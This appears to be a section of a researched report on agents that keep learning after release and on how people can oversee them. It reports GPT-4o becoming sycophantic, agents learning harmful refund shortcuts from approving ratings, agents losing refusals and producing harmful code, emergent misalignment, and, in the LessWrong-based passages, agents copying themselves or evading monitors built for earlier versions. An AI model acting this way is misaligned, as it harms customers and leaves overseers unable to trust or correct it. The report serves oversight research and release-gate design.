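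By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to consider users' long-term satisfaction. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good.

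The episode is only partly a case of continual learning. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch. Each was a separate training run that combined many changes, and only some of the training material came from users' reactions. OpenAI's explanation is also tentative, and the company has published no experiment that isolates the effect of those reactions. But the delay before the rollback is worrying for products that learn faster. About three days passed between the end of the rollout and the start of the rollback, enough time for a product on Cursor's five-hour cycle to release 14 more versions, each trained on users' reactions to the one before.

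## Experiments on faulty lessons, drift and lost safeguards

OpenAI could only infer why GPT-4o had become sycophantic, because the update changed several things at once. In laboratory experiments, researchers can change one thing at a time and observe its effect. They have found that a learning agent can write faulty lessons from good experience, misapply a sound procedure, keep following a rule after it has changed, and stop refusing harmful requests. Some of these failures are drift, a gradual change that nobody chose, but an agent can also fail after a single case.

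### Rewriting lessons until they fail

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* describes experiments on whether an agent can write faulty lessons even when it learns from correct answers. The tasks were ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 puzzles in one set without any memory. It then went through them repeatedly, and after each puzzle it was shown the correct solution and rewrote its stored lessons. By the tenth round it solved only about 53% of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds.

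The size of that fall is misleading, because a model that solves a puzzle once may miss it the next time. A larger version of the experiment used 33 puzzles and ten complete runs. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle at least once but averaged only 58.5% per run. The average was 55.1% after one round of rewriting and 38.5% after ten. The drop between the first and tenth rounds is about three times the usual variation between runs, and the choice of puzzles can't explain it.

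The model made three kinds of mistake when it rewrote its lessons. It merged cases that only looked alike, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and, after a run of similar cases, wrote lessons that fitted only those cases. The shop's agent might shorten "For parcels delivered in December, accept returns until 31 January" to "Accept returns until 31 January". The next rewrite would start from the shortened version, so the agent could not recover the condition unless the harness had kept the original case. Even one bad entry can substantially lower an agent's success rate. On a simulated shopping site, a stored procedure led an agent to click "Next" repeatedly instead of "Buy Now", and the agent's success rate rose when the researchers deleted that procedure.

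Several versions scored between constant rewriting (43.2%) and unedited traces (76.6%). The model scored 50.0% when it could add lessons but not edit old ones, and 64.0% when it could also delete lessons. It scored 70.0% when it could only add lessons and did not see the old ones while writing, probably because an error in one lesson could no longer influence the next.

The simplest remedy is therefore to keep the original traces and stop the agent from editing its lessons in place. This is not enough on its own, because traces accumulate without limit, and Hu and colleagues found that traces lose their advantage when tasks vary.

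Newer models have the same problem. In another test, a coding agent could inspect, revise or delete anything in its memory.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best score on a noisy curve is partly luck, so some decline from it was to be expected. If the test had 50 puzzles, like similar tests in the paper, a ten-point difference is only five puzzles. But all four models declined by at least ten points, and only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its score without memory, so using a stronger model evidently doesn't solve the problem by itself.

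### Copying old mistakes

An agent's traces include its errors. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an agent retrieves those errors. One of their agents wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. It started with 100 stored examples, retrieved four for each question, and worked through 2,392 questions. A second agent predicted the path a car should take, and a third identified types of attack in network traffic. All three ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

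The researchers varied the rules for which of its own attempts each agent stored. The strictest rule, a stand-in for a careful human reviewer, kept only attempts that matched the known correct answer or came close enough to it.

| Attempts added to the memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
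| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything gave worse results than storing nothing new. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience-following: the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output, whether or not that output was right. If the shop's agent stores one wrongful refusal, it will tend to refuse the next similar customer, and storing that refusal gives it two wrong examples to copy.

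To check this explanation, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. The agent with corrected paths immediately did better than the ordinary agent. Its advantage kept growing under the two looser storage rules, as would be expected if errors were causing further errors. Under the strict rule, the ordinary agent gradually caught up.

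Xiong and colleagues also tested a way to remove bad examples. Once an agent has used a stored example more than a set number of times, the harness averages the scores of the tasks in which the agent used it and deletes the example if the average is too low. For instance, if the shop's agent retrieved an old case five times and made the right decision only once, the average would be 0.2, and a harness with a threshold of 0.5 would delete the case. With correct scores, this deletion method raised the patient-records agent's performance from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. A version that deleted only examples that were both unhelpful and rarely used recently kept 248 records instead of 1,012 and did just as well on patient records, at 42.9%.

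However, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model was the judge, because a poor judge also deletes good examples. How well deletion works therefore depends on the quality of the feedback, and few firms know the right answer to every case. Outsiders can also plant false memories in an agent's store.

### Misapplied skills

A skill file can make an agent fail even when everything in the file is true. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked for such cases with Claude Opus 4.6. They took tasks with automatic checks from two benchmarks. Each task came with a skill, and the researchers added as many as five public skills with similar descriptions. The agent then attempted the same task with different skills or with none. When it failed with one skill but passed with another or with none, the researchers read both traces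 to find out what the skill had changed. They confirmed 125 failures of this kind.

Skills meant for other jobs explained only 2 of the 125 cases. In 86 cases the skill was relevant, but the agent followed it so closely that it got part of the task wrong, left part out, or ran out of time. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, the agent divided net exports by GDP but didn't multiply by 100, so every value was a hundred times too small. In another task, the agent had to make four kinds of setting adjustable, but it provided only the three shown in the skill's example. In 24 cases the agent did plausible work but put the files in the wrong place. In the remaining 13, it worked with different software from the grader's, for instance because it had installed a newer version of a library.

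Dong and colleagues deliberately collected failures, so these figures can't show how often skills do harm. In 87 of the 125 cases, the agent passed with a different skill, so the original skill was worse than another but not necessarily worse than none. The other 38 cases, in which the agent passed without a skill, are the clearest evidence of harm.

Dong and colleagues also found 182 cases in which the agent passed but used more than twice as much text or time as in the comparison attempt. The most common cause, in 67 of them, was too much checking. A checklist may lead an agent to carry out every check, even on a trivial task. For example, a skill for refunds might require three database searches before the agent can return five euros. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the stored attempts encouraged agents to skip checks.

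Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, give a better idea of how often skills help. They made 528 matched comparisons on command-line and other computer tasks, using GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with a skill, 59.1% without one, and 55.9% when they read cleaned-up traces of the same past attempts. The average gain was small partly because benefits and harms offset each other. With skills, software setup problems fell from 5.3% of attempts to 0.2%, but agents misapplied or ignored the skill in 10.0% of attempts.

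Jiang and colleagues had a model write each skill from five past attempts and varied how many of the five had succeeded. In all six combinations of model and benchmark, skills written from successes alone improved performance compared with having no skill, and skills written from failures alone reduced it. On one set of command-line tasks, for example, Codex succeeded 59.4% of the time without a skill, 75.5% with skills from five successes, and 51.6% with skills from five failures.

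This seems to contradict the results for KEEL, the system described earlier, whose lessons from mistakes were more useful than its skills. The likely explanation is that a failure shows what to avoid but seldom what to do. KEEL turned failures into warnings and recorded a correction only when the automatic checks pointed to a cause. A skill, however, has to describe a whole procedure, and five failures contain no example of one that works.

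The writer of a skill also needs labels showing which attempts succeeded. When Gemini wrote skills from three successes and two failures, agents using them succeeded 74.6% of the time. When the researchers hid the labels, the success rate fell to 40.0%, below the 50.0% Gemini achieved without a skill. Keeping the labels takes almost no effort and is probably the best-supported remedy for bad skills.

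KEEL guards against the errors that Dong and colleagues found. Before each task, it copies the task's own requirements, such as file locations and formats, into a separate list, and the agent may not let a skill override them. Fan and colleagues tested KEEL only with this list in place, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from it. Dong and colleagues built a tool, SkillTriage, that compares a failed attempt with a successful one to identify the cause. Its diagnoses matched the researchers' on 89% of the failures and 73% of the costly successes. But it starts from cases in which people have already confirmed that a skill did harm, so a firm can use it to help repair a skill but needs another way to notice that the skill is harmful.

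### Ageing

Even a correct lesson becomes wrong when the rule behind it changes. Suppose the shop cuts its return period from thirty days to twenty-one. The agent's memory then holds one note about the new period and hundreds of old cases that use thirty days, so a search for similar cases will mostly find the old ones.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark that measures this and other kinds of decline. A program generated work histories for six kinds of assistant, such as one that manages a user's budget and diet and one that tracks decisions across a company's projects. Each history covered 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens. As the sessions went on, facts changed and similar facts about other people or projects accumulated. The researchers compared ten memory designs by questioning the agents at ten points between session 8 and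 session 50. The table shows five of these designs, all running on GPT-6 Luna.

| Memory design | Facts missing from the store at the end | Changed facts answered with an old value | Accuracy lost on facts still in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through the raw conversations | 0% | 54% | 37 points |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 85% | 22 points |
| Running summary | 56% | 13% | 21 points |
| Store that the model keeps condensing | 97% | 4% | 17 points |
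| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 6% | 3 points |

The designs that kept everything often gave outdated answers. The condensed store tracked the latest value of whatever had changed recently but lost nearly everything else. The self-managed notes did well on all these measures, but only with a capable model. With the older GPT-4o mini, they lost 76% of the facts and gave outdated values half the time.

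The last column measures memory dilution, in which similar entries crowd out the right one. Users would find it hard to spot, because the agent usually gives a confident wrong answer, such as another client's budget, instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The questions called for only a value, which discouraged such admissions, so agents in real use may make them a little more often.

A firm can't repair its agent without knowing which part has failed. Zhu and colleagues find out by replacing parts of the memory with perfect substitutes. Suppose an agent answers 50% of the questions correctly on its own. It answers 70% when the researchers give it the right entries from its own store, and 95% when they give it the relevant passages from the original conversations. The errors then divide as follows:

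- Use: 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, because the agent had the evidence and still answered wrongly.
- Writing: 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, because the conversations contained the answer but the store no longer supplied it.
- Search: 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, because the store contained the answer but the search missed it.

In this example, better search would recover at most 20 points, and most of the loss would remain.

In the study, a stronger model came closest to a remedy, but it helped only with the steps that the model carried out. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-6 Luna cut outdated answers from 50% to 6% when the model managed its own notes, but only from 57% to 54% when it just read what a search engine had found.

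Changing the model can even do harm. A condensed store that Claude Haiku 4.5 maintained throughout had lost 30% of its facts by the end. When the newer Haiku 5.5 replaced it at session 30, the loss was 64 percentage points greater, because Haiku 5.5 discards far more when it condenses. Stores that kept every conversation were unaffected. This is another reason to test a memory store after changing the model, and to keep testing for some weeks, since the damage builds up only as the new model rewrites the existing store.

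KEEL retires contradicted claims to deal with outdated knowledge, but only in its skills. Its lessons from mistakes cannot be marked as retired, so a warning about a rule that no longer exists could stay in use. Fan and colleagues did not report a separate test of whether retiring claims improves results.

*Learning on the Job* cites a study by Zahn and Chana in which condensing an agent's running memory lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped limits on its behaviour. If the shop's agent lost the line "ask a supervisor before refunding more than 200 euros", it would start approving larger refunds without asking.

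### Loss of safe behaviour through memory and tools

Agents can also lose safe behaviour that developers trained into the model, even when its weights don't change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B practise on ordinary software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies that worked. They then asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies in its input and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

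The strategies came from legitimate repair work, so the harm was a side effect. Shao and colleagues think agents rely too heavily on past experience. Notes on how to complete coding tasks may lead a model to treat the next request as another task to complete. However, the comparison was with an agent that had no notes, so any long block of programming advice might have had a similar effect, even if it did not come from the agent's own experience.

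In a second experiment, researchers wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each history, a shortcut had earned good feedback, such as refunding customers who had not asked for a refund. The agent then received a new case in which the shortcut would harm the customer or the business. None of the seven models took the harmful action without the history, but with it, leading models of the time such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, Gemini reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had worked before.

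The histories were artificial, and each pointed towards one shortcut, so Shao and colleagues also let a service agent build up its own history over 100 rounds with simulated customers. They tested it on ten cases after every ten rounds. The agent behaved well until round 50. Over the next ten rounds it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. By round 60 its behaviour on the test cases had collapsed. This was one run with ten test cases, but it shows that a memory store can turn harmful within ten rounds, which could fall between two weekly inspections.

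The remedy for both problems was a one-sentence instruction, added to the input, to treat memories as references, not rules, and to decide each case independently. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering only about a quarter of those lost, and working harmful code fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the 40 histories, the average rate of harmful actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

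Agents that write their own tools carry a related risk. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and prompted the agent to write a small program. The second was similar but could be dangerous without extra security checks. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time, either because the program had a security flaw or because they used a sound program carelessly. The researchers propose scanning each new tool and checking it again before reuse, but did not test this.

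An explicit one-line instruction to assess safety first made an agent that adopts tools from the internet much more cautious, but did not fully protect it. When projects contained hidden malicious code, the most cautious of six models rejected only 7.3% of them without the instruction. With it, the rate rose to 69.0%, so the agent would still adopt nearly a third of the malicious projects.

An agent can also become less safe when software optimises the order of its steps. One optimiser, run only to improve programming scores, produced a workflow that generates three answers and combines them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was harmful. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and adding a safety instruction to the combining step raised it only to 13.1%.

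### Training that weakens refusals or spreads bad behaviour

Weight updates can erode safe behaviour too. Shao and colleagues examined models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming problems and learns by solving them. Every model became less safe, although its training problems contained nothing openly harmful. When they repeated the training and tested safety every ten steps, it declined gradually, unlike the sudden collapse of the refund agent. A different agent, which operated a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding fraudulent websites after it trained on tasks matched to its own failures.

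Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below its original rate. So a firm that trains its agent to handle refunds better can't assume that the agent will keep refusing what it refused before, and a short round of safety training may not restore those refusals.

Training a model on bad examples in one subject can make it misbehave in others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports another example in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Training on risky financial material raised the model's share of misaligned answers, broadly those that are harmful or deceptive, from zero to 40.7%.

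The same paper tests a remedy called activation steering. While the model generates an answer, a program adds a fixed pattern to its activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, to push it towards honesty. The pattern came from the model as it was before the harmful training. Steering cut misaligned answers to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. On a separate honesty test, the steered model scored 79.4% and 74.6%, against 56.3% for the original. Steering repaired honesty more fully than behaviour in general, and the effects of the harmful training remained in the weights.

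Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to prevent the problem by changing the learning schedule, which sets how strongly each stage of training alters the weights. They found no schedule that taught the narrow task equally well and left the model clearly better aligned. They also found that a model can answer some questions badly and others well after the same training, so a short list of safety questions could miss the damage. The model's activations before the training partly predicted which answers would get worse, which might eventually help testers choose better questions.

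Deliberately harmful training data is an extreme case, but a deployed agent could collect similar data if, for instance, customers approve of risky investment tips and the firm trains on that approval. None of these studies involved training an agent on such mixed feedback from real customers, so it is unclear how much harmful data it takes to cause broad misbehaviour in practice.

### Constructed tests and real use

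None of these experiments followed an agent through months of work for real customers. The longest, Xiong and colleagues' run of 2,392 questions, used real hospital records, but the researchers knew every answer in advance and the model was small. The test of newer models that managed their own memories lasted 400 steps and consisted of puzzles. AgingBench's main sessions came from a generator that deliberately inserted competing and changing facts. This works well for separating causes but is a poor guide to how often they occur, since a real shop may change its refund rule only twice a year.

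Of the four failures, the loss of safe behaviour has the least evidence from current models. Tests of rewriting included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and tests of ageing included GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. For the loss of safe behaviour, the strongest models Shao and colleagues tested date from 2025, and Llama 3.3 dates from 2024. Developers may have trained newer models to resist these effects, or the effects may have persisted.

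One of the mechanisms in Shao and colleagues' tests has already appeared in real products. Their refund agent learned to be generous because that earned high ratings, much as GPT-4o learned to flatter users because that earned approving clicks, although only GPT-4o's weights changed. This precedent makes learned shortcuts the most believable of the constructed results, but the 60% rate of harmful actions depends on histories that the researchers wrote.

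Constructed tests can also make agents look better than they are. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that success rates fell as conditions became more realistic, moving from skills placed directly in the agent's input to skills it had to find in a large collection. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem when they replaced direct questions with requests that depended on a remembered fact. For example, an agent that can name the user's gym when asked may still leave the name out of an email to "my gym". The accuracy of every memory design they tested this way started falling in the earliest sessions.

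## Human oversight of agents that change after release

A firm tests and approves one version of an agent, but the agent keeps changing as it learns. Suppose the owner of the online shop tests and approves her refund agent on 1 March. By 1 April it has written ninety lessons from its own cases, so her customers are dealing with a version that nobody has tested. If a vendor sells the same agent to 500 shops and each copy learns separately, there are 500 different untested versions. Some may have the faults described in the previous section, such as a dropped condition or a weakened refusal, which may go unnoticed until a case triggers them.

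### What a reviewer can inspect

The most direct check is for a reviewer to inspect what the agent has learned before it affects anyone. How much this reveals depends on where the agent stores that knowledge.

| Where the lesson is | What a reviewer can read | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Text lesson or skill file | Every word, and what changed since the last version | Delete the entry and anything derived from it |
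| Changed tool | The program's code | Restore the old program |
| Compressed numerical memory | At most the text it came from | Delete the whole memory |
| Weights | Only the training material | Load an earlier version |

Lessons stored as text are the easiest to check, but a careful reader can still approve a harmful one. Strategies that Shao and colleagues' coding agent learned from ordinary software repairs made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A reviewer would probably have found nothing wrong with these strategies, because the harm appeared only when the model used them. A reviewer therefore needs to read each new lesson and also run the agent with it.

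A programmer can read a changed tool and test it on chosen inputs, for instance to check that a refund calculator gives the right last day for a parcel delivered on 31 December. Predicting where the agent will use the tool is harder. A program that issues refunds may be harmless when it handles only staff requests but dangerous once the agent runs it for customers, so the reviewer also has to check the program's permissions.

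Some systems compress experience into numbers that the model loads in place of text, as Cartridges does with whole documents. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a LessWrong sequence on continual learning, suggests that such memories could be easier to interpret than a model's other internals, because each may correspond to an identifiable text. But a reviewer who reads that text still doesn't know what survived the compression, and only a test would reveal whether the shop's December exception was lost.

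When an update changes an agent's weights, a reviewer can read only the training material. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's learned refusal of harmful requests is stored in the same weights that later learning changes, with no barrier between the two. Nobody can confirm by inspecting the weights that an update about refunds, for example, changed only how the agent handles refunds.

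The LessWrong post also distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can take an agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. According to the post, the risks are much more severe when updates are both unbounded and unreadable. A notes file with room for fifty lessons is fairly safe because its size is bounded and its owner can read it and, if necessary, empty it. The sequence's next post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, therefore favours methods that shift learning towards text. The first post acknowledges, however, that an agent that keeps everything it has learned in ordinary files could copy itself elsewhere more easily than one that would have to copy its weights.

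### A release gate, step by step

A release gate is the set of tests and approvals that an update must pass before it reaches users. The shop's gate begins when the harness records the experience. Besides the trace and the feedback, the harness should save who gave the feedback and which model, notes and tools were in use. Without these details, nobody can later work out which version of the agent refused a customer or whose correction led it to do so.

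The agent or a training program then **proposes a change** without touching the live version. A proposed text lesson could be a single line with the condition under which it applies and a link to the case behind it. A proposed weight change would be a new adapter and the list of examples that produced it. Failures are easier to trace when proposals are small. If a weekly update of forty lessons fails a test, someone has to find out which lesson or combination of lessons caused the failure.

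Next, the firm **tests the whole agent** with the proposed change in place. The test needs new cases that the lesson should fix, with details altered so that the agent can't just repeat an answer. It also needs old cases about exchanges and customs, and safety cases, such as a customer who claims to be the owner or asks for a refund above the agent's limit. An average score isn't enough, because an update that fixes ten cases and breaks ten others leaves the average unchanged. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for software that plans a car's path, therefore compares every update with the version it started from and counts the cases that got worse. It also repeats the training from a different random starting point to separate the effect of update order from luck.

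The timing of tests matters if an agent keeps serving customers while it trains. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested small networks as often as after every update and found severe drops in performance just after the networks switched to a new task. A test at the end of training can miss these drops if the network has recovered by then. Testing so often takes a lot of computation, and it is simpler to train a copy and leave the live agent unchanged until the copy is ready.

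A person then **approves or rejects** the update. The preprint on a model that edited its own weights calls for human approval of each new model. For notes, it makes sense to apply more scrutiny when a mistake would do more harm. The shop could accept a courier's new telephone number based on automatic tests alone, but require the owner's approval for any lesson that changes who gets money.

The firm first releases the approved version to a few users, perhaps one customer in ten, and monitors how it compares with the old version. A decision can be wrong even if nobody complains, so someone should check a random sample of the cases that drew no complaints, and track how often the agent gives refunds, refuses requests and transfers customers to staff.

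If the new version does worse, the firm rolls it back. The firm has to restore the previous notes, tools and model together, because old weights with new notes would be another untested combination. It also has to remove the feedback that caused the fault from the queue, or the agent will learn the same fault again the following week. Rolling back doesn't correct decisions already made, so the shop still needs its records to find the customers the faulty version refused.

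### Two illustrations of what a gate can miss

Both of these calculations use invented failure rates. In the first, each weekly update has a 1% chance of containing a regression that the gate fails to notice, and the chances are independent. The probability of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.99⁵² = 0.41

or 41%. With daily updates it would be 97%. The independence assumption is generous in one way and harsh in another. A flaw in the tests could let through the same kind of regression week after week, while a later update might repair an earlier fault by accident. Still, a gate that looks excellent for one update can be inadequate for a year of them.

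The second illustration concerns the size of the test. Suppose the old version fails 2% of cases and the new one fails 4%. The firm wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size (the test's power), and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. It needs about this many runs of each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.02 · 0.98 + 0.04 · 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

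The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk, split between both directions, and the 80% power, respectively. The other factors are the random variation in the results and the square of the difference that the test has to detect.

A shop with 200 customers a day can't reach that number through live monitoring before the next weekly update. Even if it gave each version half its customers and learned the true outcome of every case, it would have only 700 results per version after a week. If it gave the new version one customer in ten, it would need 57 days. The shop has to update less often, test on stored cases, or accept that its monitoring will detect only large failures.

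Testing the old and new versions of an agent on the same stored cases reduces the number of cases needed to detect a decline in performance. In the best case, where the new version fails every case the old one failed plus another 2% of all cases, about 390 cases are enough. Rare but serious failures require more. To be 95% confident that an agent makes some dangerous mistake in fewer than one case in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 runs in which the mistake never occurs.

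### Testing where learning might lead

This kind of testing becomes impractical when hundreds of copies each learn separately. Checking 500 copies once a month would take 570,000 runs. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying the paths an agent's development may take, so that testers don't have to examine every version.

They describe an agent's output as a draw from the probability distribution

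p(· | z, x)

where x is the input and z is the agent's internal state, including its notes and weights. For a frozen agent without memory, z is the same on every occasion, so tests before release tell us something about all later use. For a learning agent, z depends on what has happened to that copy. The same request can get a different answer next month, or in another shop.

Developers set up their monitors using the released version of an agent, so the monitors don't solve the problem of overseeing an agent that changes after release. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may raise false alarms about things the agent has since learned to do properly, and miss new kinds of failure. Some changes would come from ordinary use, as when a coding agent that helps a security researcher becomes skilled at attacking software as a side effect. An attacker could also steer the learning deliberately,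 for example through a long series of chemistry questions that each look harmless.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators build sandboxes in which an agent goes through many simulated sessions before release. Some sessions would follow a script, some would use simulated customers who react to the agent, and some would let the agent choose its next step. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning and measure what the agent can do and what it tends to do. From many runs, they could estimate how often normal use leads to bad behaviour and how much effort an attacker would need to produce it.

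The same runs would provide training data for a second tool, a predictive monitor, which would forecast an agent's behaviour from its current state and the inputs it is about to receive. In the shop, it might warn that another week of favourable reviews from refunded customers is likely to make the agent too generous with refunds. The owner could then intervene before those refunds went out.

Forecasting of this kind works only if small differences in experience produce small differences in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that this may be false. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially, so forecasts fail beyond a certain horizon even when the laws are known. An agent might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and its early cases could determine which one it settles into. One copy of the refund agent might become generous, earn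 high ratings and grow more generous still, while another settles into refusing refunds. Even if every sandbox run ends well, the deployed agent could still settle into a bad pattern that none of the runs reached.

Nobody knows how common these problems are in real agents. The sudden collapse of Shao and colleagues' refund agent is at least a reason not to assume that behaviour changes smoothly, though a single run is not evidence of chaos. Pacchiardi and colleagues reasonably argue for finding out how common the problems are by starting to run such tests on today's agents, but their paper reports no experiment. They cite only one working predictive monitor, and it forecasts how a model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates within one conversation, which is much easier than forecasting behaviour over months of work.

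The LessWrong post raises a further difficulty with sandboxes. Automated tools can already put a frozen model through thousands of test scenarios. But after months of work, an agent's memory contains long chains of events in which one decision led to the next, and a generated memory of the same size may not resemble it. Realistic memories would also make each audit more expensive. The post raises the concern that companies will test without realistic memories and hope the results carry over, although it expresses cautious optimism that this would be enough for bounded learning in text.

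Their deeper concern is that an agent that learns at work acquires some of its abilities and habits after safety training and testing, from tasks that nobody chose with safety in mind. Until now, developers have been able to apply safety training and tests after a model acquired its abilities. The post compares such agents to employees who become less honest about their time when their firm rewards billable hours. It also argues that agents may reflect on their goals and save the conclusions, and that copies with a shared memory could pass bad values to one another. These last two possibilities rest mostly on argument. The concern about habits learned at work has some experimental support, since agents in Shao and colleagues' tests learned harmful shortcuts from approving feedback.

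Readable memory also helps detect attacks, because a filter can examine what an agent has retained as well as what it was shown. An attacker who presents harmful lessons one at a time is hard to detect from any single message, but may be easier to detect from the accumulated notes.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend two safeguards to developers that don't depend on accurate long-range forecasts. A firm could adopt these more easily than any other idea in the two works. The first limits an agent's accumulated experience to an amount whose effects its developers can reliably predict. For instance, a firm could pause learning after twenty new lessons until someone has rerun the tests. The second automatically pauses or reverses learning when a monitor detects something unfamiliar.

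### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in having rules specifically for systems that keep learning. These rules apply only to high-risk systems, which include some medical devices and systems used for recruitment or credit scoring. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but the shop's refund agent almost certainly would not.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice unusual behaviour, override its output, stop it, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. The article doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each thing the system learns.

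Article 15(4), as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a recruitment agent ranks graduates of one university highly, and the employer interviews only them. All the successful hires will then come from that university, which will reinforce the agent's ranking. The provider could reduce the problem by having the employer interview some applicants regardless of their rank. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory authority, has a separate part on systems that continue to learn, which covers types of degradation and plans to mitigate them.

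Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal release gate. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must pass a new one after a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change that results from learning doesn't count as one if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128*, one of the Act's explanatory passages, adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that time.

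This exemption suits a system whose possible changes are known, such as one that adjusts a threshold between two limits. It is much less clear how the exemption applies to an agent that writes its own lessons, because nobody can list those lessons beforehand. A provider could instead define limits and a procedure: the agent may learn each employer's job requirements, may not use an applicant's age, and must pass a fixed set of tests before any update goes live. The article leaves open whether this counts as determining the changes in advance. For recruitment and most other listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment for approval itself, without an independent body.

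Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check that it still complies. This is probably the most important of the four duties for a learning agent, because it is the only one that continues throughout the agent's lifetime.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The postponement doesn't mention the parts of the Act that contain Articles 43 and 72, but it does cover the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so these two articles will have little practical effect before the same dates. The Omnibus also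 gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

For systems already on the market by then, the requirements apply only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A provider could release a recruitment agent in November 2027 and let it learn for years. Regulators would then have to decide whether what it had learned counted as a significant design change, and the text contains no test for this.

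### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with approving changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with a new device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application each time. Congress put this into law in December 2022.

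The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol that covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how updates reach users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. A change that fails its tests can't go ahead under the plan, and one that the plan doesn't cover may need a new application.

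One example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software shows nurses and other non-specialists how to hold an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for medical AI, the FDA highlighted the device partly because the manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

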